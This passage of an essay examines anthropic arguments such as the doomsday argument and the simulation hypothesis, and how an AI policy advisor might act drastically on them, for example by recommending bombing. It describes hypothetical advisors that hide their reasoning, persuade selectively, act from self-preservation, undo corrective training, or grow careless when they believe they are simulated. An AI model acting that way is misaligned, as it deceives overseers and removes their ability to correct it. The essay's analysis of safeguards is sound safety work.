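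The instability arises only if we treat a person as equally likely to be any of their exact duplicates, so that someone whose duplicates are mostly random should think they are random too. Adlam rejects this assumption. Even if we accept it, Carroll's argument shows which theories a person can't reasonably believe, but not how long the universe will last. Carlsmith's worry about the simulation argument has the same structure.

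### Physical tests of the simulation hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis looks easier to test, because a computer might leave traces. In 2012 Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed looking for them in cosmic rays, a test that Greene advises against pursuing. Physicists already simulate tiny volumes of nuclear matter by dividing space and time into a cubic grid, and the three asked what we would see if our universe were simulated the same way. A grid limits the energy a particle can have, since nothing can vary over less than one grid step. The highest-energy cosmic rays therefore imply that any such grid has a spacing of no more than about 2 × 10^−27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. A cubic grid also has preferred directions, so the most energetic rays might arrive in a pattern that follows its axes.

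If astronomers found a pattern suggesting that space has a grid-like structure, it would be a major discovery, but space could have that structure without being simulated. If they found no such pattern, they would rule out only one crude simulation design. Suppose someone assigns a 25 percent probability to being simulated and thinks one simulation in a hundred would show the pattern. A clear negative result would lower the probability of being simulated to 24.8 percent.

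In a 2025 paper, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarse version of the Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found all three out of reach for any civilisation in a universe with the same physics as ours. This is a real difficulty for Bostrom's argument, which is about civilisations like ours simulating their own past. But it assumes that the simulation computes the physics in detail. A simulator interested in people could compute a neutrino only when a detector records one, or supply the reading without computing the neutrino at all. Vazza also accepts that our universe could be simulated in one with very different physics, and people inside a simulation have no measurements of the physics outside it.

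The physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and their colleagues claimed to rule out the simulation hypothesis by logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicists infer that no set of computational rules can capture all of physical reality, and that the universe therefore can't be a simulation, since a simulation runs on such rules. But a computer can run a set of rules without being able to prove every truth about what they produce. An ordinary laptop can run the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, although no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. A simulator likewise only has to produce the next moment of its world. Even if the universe contained something that no computer could reproduce, a simulation of one planet's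 inhabitants might not need to include it.

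## How an AI advisor could act on such arguments, and what would check it

No experiment or survey settles how to reason about one's own position in the world, so an AI advisor's view would depend on its training text, the answers its developers rewarded, and the arguments it later worked through by itself. None of these reliably corrects a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher Bradford Saad, one of the judges, says his research topics include the risk that AI agents will cause catastrophes through philosophical errors.

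### Where an advisor's view would come from

According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the weights of every current language model encode a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, including popular articles and informal commentary. An advisor built on such a model was therefore probably trained on the doomsday argument and the main replies to it. But *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that models' outputs mostly reflect how common each view is in their training text. This favors a common view over a correct but less common one. It could matter for the anthropic shadow, which people described as an established bias for more than a decade before Thomas published his rebuttal.

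Developers then reward the model for good answers. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers, and the rewards make the model better at long chains of reasoning. Philosophy has no such check. Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares it with drawing hands, which image generators used to do badly. Anyone can recognise a bad hand, and developers can always photograph more good ones, but good philosophy is scarce in the training data, and a lot of unhelpful text is also labelled philosophy. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* adds that even long-range forecasting is easier to train, because developers can grade older or shorter forecasts, whereas philosophy never gets feedback of that kind.

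This training therefore strengthens a model's ability to carry an argument through many steps without testing its starting assumption. In anthropic reasoning, that assumption is usually what people dispute. If developers include Sleeping Beauty among their checkable puzzles, they have to put either one-third or one-half in the answer key, and the model will learn to give that answer confidently.

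A developer might also teach an anthropic view on purpose. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview in which AI systems regard their reality as a simulation, to reduce deception where training on human ratings isn't enough. It also proposes experiments to test whether this works. Even if it does, an advisor that held the belief could apply it to other questions, such as whether the distant future matters or whether an outbreak is real. It could also become less careful, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it thought it was in a simulation.

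Finally, an advisor that spends days on a question about the next century may come across the birth-rank argument partway through and find it convincing. The forum post about AI and the doomsday argument warns that an AI could switch quickly from ordinary estimates to panic in this way. Testing before release could easily miss the switch. If it happens in one run in 10,000, a developer that checks 1,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, but a million runs after release would produce about a hundred cases.

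### What current models answer

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published an early study of models' decision theory in December 2024, using questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. According to a later forum post, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the study found that models that did better on decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were more capable models in general. Those models are long out of date. In June 2025, another forum user found that every then-current model he tried took one box.

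The later post extends this to Sleeping Beauty and reports a test of seven models current in early 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave heads a probability of one-third in Sleeping Beauty. They tended to be more confident about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem, and the tester believed the opposite is true of people. The test was informal. It asked for "personal" answers, which may have influenced the result, and the models' stated confidence shifted with small changes in wording.

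A variation on Newcomb's problem showed that models can agree on a case for different reasons. The tester reduced the prize in the closed box from $1 million to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average, and taking both about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok made the same calculation as DeepSeek and still took one. Seven models that agree on Sleeping Beauty might likewise give different answers about human extinction.

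The post offers several explanations for the agreement. One-third may be more common in the training text or easier to argue for, human raters may prefer it, it may correlate with general ability, or it may be correct. Only the last would make the agreement good evidence for one-third, and the test can't distinguish between the explanations.

Claude could also sometimes be talked out of its answer. After reading a series of posts and going through the reasoning with the tester, it adopted the "double halfer" position with 55 percent confidence. Double halfers give heads a probability of one-half on waking and again after hearing that it is Monday. Neither this view nor the one-third answer supports the doomsday argument, so the change would not have led to closed borders. But it suggests that one conversation can change the anthropic view an advisor reasons from.

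If an advisor applied the one-third answer consistently, it would come close to the self-indication assumption (SIA). That would protect it from the birth-rank argument but push it towards favouring universes with many observers and being nearly certain that we are simulated. There is little evidence on how models answer questions about simulation. Opper's *What are the odds that we are just an AI simulation*, an informal poll by a software company, let models respond to each other. GPT-5.5 answered that the odds were "not meaningfully quantifiable", while another model treated the answers from Gemini and DeepSeek as support for leaning towards simulation.

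There appears to be no published test of how models use the doomsday argument, the anthropic shadow or the Great Filter when advising on a real decision. Researchers could easily design one by asking a model for an extinction estimate with and without a briefing that defends the self-sampling assumption (SSA), then comparing the two estimates. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* uses a similar method. It measures how far models' answers to 30 imagined futures shift when the models receive a written constitution that gives some credence to a "cosmic host", roughly a set of powerful beings elsewhere whose wishes an AI should respect.

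### From a mistaken view to a drastic act

Some philosophers have taken the doomsday argument seriously for decades, but no government has closed its borders because of it. An AI advisor would be closer to policy decisions than those philosophers are, and four features of its position would make its mistakes more dangerous.

A capable AI advisor would be good at persuasion because it can adapt its case to each minister and answer objections within seconds. It can also leave out the birth-rank argument and present only the ordinary evidence that supports the same conclusion.

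Every copy of the advisor would make the same mistake. If five independent experts each have a 10 percent chance of accepting a bad argument, the chance that most of them accept it is about 0.9 percent. If a ministry asks five copies of one model, the chance is close to 10 percent. Consulting a rival company's model helps only if that model reasons differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures similarity in reasoning by counting how often two AI agents choose the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two agents that answer at random agree about 34 percent of the time. A ministry could use a similar score to judge how much a second opinion would help.

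An AI advisor could work too fast for people to find its mistakes. In the dispute over the anthropic shadow, Thomas's reply came 14 years after the original paper, while an advisor could go from an argument to a draft order in an afternoon. Overestimating the risk of extinction also makes a review seem more dangerous than it is. If the annual risk is 1 percent, a two-week review adds about 0.04 percentage points of risk. If an advisor believes that the annual risk is 91 percent, the same review seems to add 3.5 points.

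The last feature is access to irreversible acts. Carlsmith notes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on. A mistake becomes existential only if it permanently sets us on the wrong path. Belief in imminent doom makes irreversible acts more attractive, because keeping options open has value only if someone survives to use them. If an option is worth 100 provided humanity survives, it is worth 99 to an advisor that puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and 9 to an advisor that puts it at 91 percent.

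### The 0.1 percent estimate

The forum post's figure of 0.1 percent, which seems to be the only published estimate of this danger, is the product of these eight guesses:

| Guess | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI with general human-level ability arrives within 50 years | 80% | 80% |
| The doomsday argument with SSA is valid for AI systems | 10% | 8% |
| The right way to apply it is to count AI systems | 50% | 4% |
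| The AI accepts the valid argument | 75% | 3% |
| The argument predicts doom soon | 90% | 2.7% |
| The AI has a significant drive for self-preservation | 40% | 1.08% |
| It decides to act | 50% | 0.54% |
| Nobody stops it, and a catastrophe follows | 20% | 0.108% |

The post calls the result illustrative and possibly wrong by orders of magnitude. Changing one guess at a time shows which ones matter most:

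| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11% |
| People let through only 2% of attempts, not 20% | 0.01% |
| The drive for self-preservation has a probability of 10%, not 40% | 0.03% |
| The AI doesn't need such a drive in order to act | 0.27% |
| The AI also has a 10% chance of accepting the argument if it is invalid | 0.24% |
| The same, with a 50% chance | 0.76% |

Small errors also compound. If all eight guesses are a fifth too high, correcting them lowers the result to 0.02 percent, and if all are a fifth too low, correcting them raises it to about 0.4 percent.

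The second guess, that the argument is valid, is a strange part of an estimate of this danger, because an AI can also act on an invalid argument, a point made elsewhere in the post. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of accepting an invalid argument, the invalid cases alone contribute 0.13 percent, more than the post's whole estimate.

The calculation also assumes an AI that wants to survive. For a well-meaning advisor, suppose there is no drive for self-preservation and people let only 2 percent of its attempts end in catastrophe. Keeping the 10 percent chance that it accepts an invalid argument gives about 0.06 percent, which is no more certain than the original figure. The estimate depends mainly on how often a model accepts a bad anthropic argument, which developers could measure, and how often people stop it.

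### Whether a better reasoner would make the mistake

An AI capable of persuading governments may also be able to spot a bad argument, which is one reason for calm. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be able to do philosophy as people do, and thinks getting them to use that ability is the harder problem. He also thinks an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone can often ask people when it is unsure. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that most of the behaviour people fear from it, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, is wrong.

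Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, gives about a 60 percent chance in *Can AI do philosophy?* that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that evolution never selected people for philosophical insight, yet general intelligence gave them some, so the same could happen with AI. He thinks current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. He gives Sleeping Beauty as an example of a difficult question he claims to know the answer to. His answer is one-third, but philosophers are still divided.

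People can also refuse absurd advice, and ordinary evidence usually outweighs anthropic and simulation arguments. If the chance that a new drug will end humanity is one in a trillion, an argument that raises it a thousandfold makes it one in a billion, which is still too small to change anyone's decision.

Dai worries that we don't know how to tell whether an AI is good at philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he considers training a model to imitate human philosophical reasoning. He says that without understanding how that reasoning works, we have no good way to know that the model won't reach different answers from ours. In the discussion of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he remarks that almost nobody trusts current systems to do philosophy, but that many more people might trust ones that only appeared better. Another commenter points out that philosophers can't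 agree on the standard, and that an answer analytic philosophers regard as clear may not count as philosophy at all to followers of Derrida.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways around the problem. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can produce. In an interview published by Forethought, a research organisation, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

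The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that system on the rest. The plan is weak on anthropic questions because SSA and SIA give the same answers about weather, elections, proteins and nearly everything else one can check. Two systems that differed only in their anthropic rule would therefore get the same score. Agreement between systems, which Bentham's Bulldog suggests as a further sign of truth, is weak evidence if they all learned from the same forums.

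Dai is right that nobody could certify an advisor's anthropic reasoning today. But Carlsmith replies that people don't need to solve every philosophical problem in advance if they can take the next few steps well. An advisor with a wrong theory does little damage if it can't take irreversible actions based on that theory.

### An emergency halt, with and without the adjustment

Suppose factories in several countries make medicines with a new engineered microbe. Specialists estimate a 1 percent chance that it will kill everyone within a year. That is already terrible, since 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and the health ministry's advisor is right to recommend an emergency halt. The question is how to get one. Governments could negotiate a halt in three months, or one government could bomb the foreign factories tomorrow. The bombing would carry a 10 percent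 chance of a war that kills two billion people, which is 200 million expected deaths. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Three months of talks would leave a quarter of the year's risk in place, or 20 million expected deaths, which is a tenth of the expected deaths from bombing. Bombing would be better only if the annual risk were above 10 percent.

Now suppose the advisor assumes that humanity will either die out this year or go on to have a thousand times as many people in total as have lived so far. Using SSA with all humans in the reference class, it raises its estimate of the risk from 1 percent to 91 percent. It then expects the talks to lead to 1.8 billion deaths, and it recommends bombing. With these stakes, the adjustment changes the decision whenever the unadjusted risk is between about 0.01 and 10 percent a year.

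The most direct safeguard would be to train the advisor to reject the doomsday argument. The forum post describes rejection as perhaps the best outcome, but questions whether developers could enforce it if a very capable AI came to think the argument was valid. The AI might treat the training as a flaw and try to reverse it. The training would also make the advisor less competent. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that since nobody has solved metaethics, the right attitude to it now seems to be confusion or uncertainty. The same is true of anthropic reasoning, so a model trained to be sure of either side would be worse at it.

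#### Reporting both estimates

The ministry could instead require the advisor to report its estimate with and without any anthropic adjustment. Ministers would see that 90 of the 91 percentage points come from birth rank and only one from the evidence about the microbe. This takes little effort, but an advisor that discounts the record of past survival may already include an anthropic assumption in its unadjusted estimate. An advisor could also hide its reasoning by reporting 91 percent as its unadjusted estimate. To guard against both problems, specialists should make their own estimate before they see the advisor's. If this takes a week, expected deaths rise by about 1.5 million in this example. The 91 percent figure might also leak, and a rival government that read it might expect to be bombed.

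#### Recomputing under rival theories

The ministry can also ask what other rules imply:

| Rule | Risk this year | Expected deaths during talks |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1% | 20 million |
| Thomas's principle, treating the 1% as a known chance | 1% | 20 million |
| Neal's full non-indexical conditioning | 1% | 20 million |
| SSA, counting people born before 2100 | about 1% | about 20 million |
| SSA, counting all humans | 91% | 1.8 billion |
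| Brewer and colleagues' full indexical conditioning, counting all humans | 91% | 1.8 billion |

The case for bombing depends on one disputed choice, which is to reason as if one were picked at random from all the humans who will ever live. A majority in the table can't settle the matter, because anyone could change the count by adding another version of SSA.

If the advisor weights each theory by how credible it is, the theory with the largest numbers dominates. With a weight of 20 percent on SSA with all humans and 80 percent on the rules that leave the risk at 1 percent, talks lead to 380 million expected deaths, and the advisor recommends bombing. A weight of only 10 percent on SSA would tip the decision. Nobody knows what the weights should be. An advisor that took them from the 2020 survey of philosophers, where 19 percent of respondents favoured one-half for Sleeping Beauty, might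 use 19 percent as its weight for SSA and recommend war.

A better check is to make the advisor apply its adjustment to every option. SSA raises the probability of any cause of extinction, including a war that the advisor itself recommends. Suppose one such war in thirty would kill everyone. Bombing then carries a 0.33 percent chance of extinction on ordinary evidence, and three months of talks carry 0.25 percent. The adjustment raises these to 77 and 71 percent, so talks are still the better option. The advisor recommended bombing because it had adjusted only the risk that bombing was meant to prevent. But if the war were less likely to end humanity, bombing would still look better under SSA, because the adjusted difference in extinction risk would outweigh the two billion deaths.

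A ministry could go further and require that ordinary evidence alone justify any irreversible act. If SSA with all humans as the reference class is correct, that rule could lead to more than a billion additional expected deaths in this case. The argument for the rule is that the adjustment comes from birth rank, so the same adjustment would apply to each later dangerous technology. A government that bombed factories on ten such occasions would have a 65 percent chance of starting at least one war.

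#### Preferring reversible steps

Talks are the reversible option, and the government could suspend production at home while they continue. This limits the damage from a mistake in either direction, but even on ordinary evidence three months of talks would mean 20 million expected deaths, and finishing in one month would prevent about 13 million of them. During a suspension, patients also go without medicines and skilled workers leave, and the suspension can become permanent because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it.

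An advisor that relies on birth rank will give an equally strong warning after three months, because its evidence will not have changed. The ministry should therefore decide in advance what ordinary findings, such as an escape in a laboratory test, would justify an extension. The preference for reversible steps also depends on whose lives count, and the figures above include only people now alive. Someone who gave great weight to all future generations might prefer bombing even at 1 percent, if the war were unlikely to end humanity. This is a dispute about values, so the advisor should state which values it used.

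#### Leaving the decision to people

People are slower than an AI advisor and also make mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophically reflective AI systems would probably get closer to the right answers than humans, and he favours handing them important decisions. If he is right, a human veto will sometimes block good advice. But his argument is about AI systems that have already shown they are good philosophers, and nobody knows how to establish that for anthropic questions.

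A veto also depends on the judgment of the people who hold it. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, by Dai, lists ways in which humanity might get hard philosophical questions right. The AI researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about the one that relies on AI systems deferring to their users. He expected that careful overseers would worry about their own values drifting, and that a deferential AI would take care not to corrupt them. Dai answered that in a fast-moving world the AI would have to ask its overseers about many things, and that the questions might mislead them. Dai also expected market demand to favour technical skill over philosophical skill. A later Forethought interview, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

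Shah's proposal makes sense if the people in charge can follow the argument and have time to consult people who disagree with it. In the microbe case, the ministers need only know that the advisor raised the risk from 1 to 91 percent because of the number of people born before us, and hear from someone who rejects that step. If the advisor can't explain the step so that the ministers understand it, they should leave the higher figure out of the decision and accept that they might be ignoring a correct warning.
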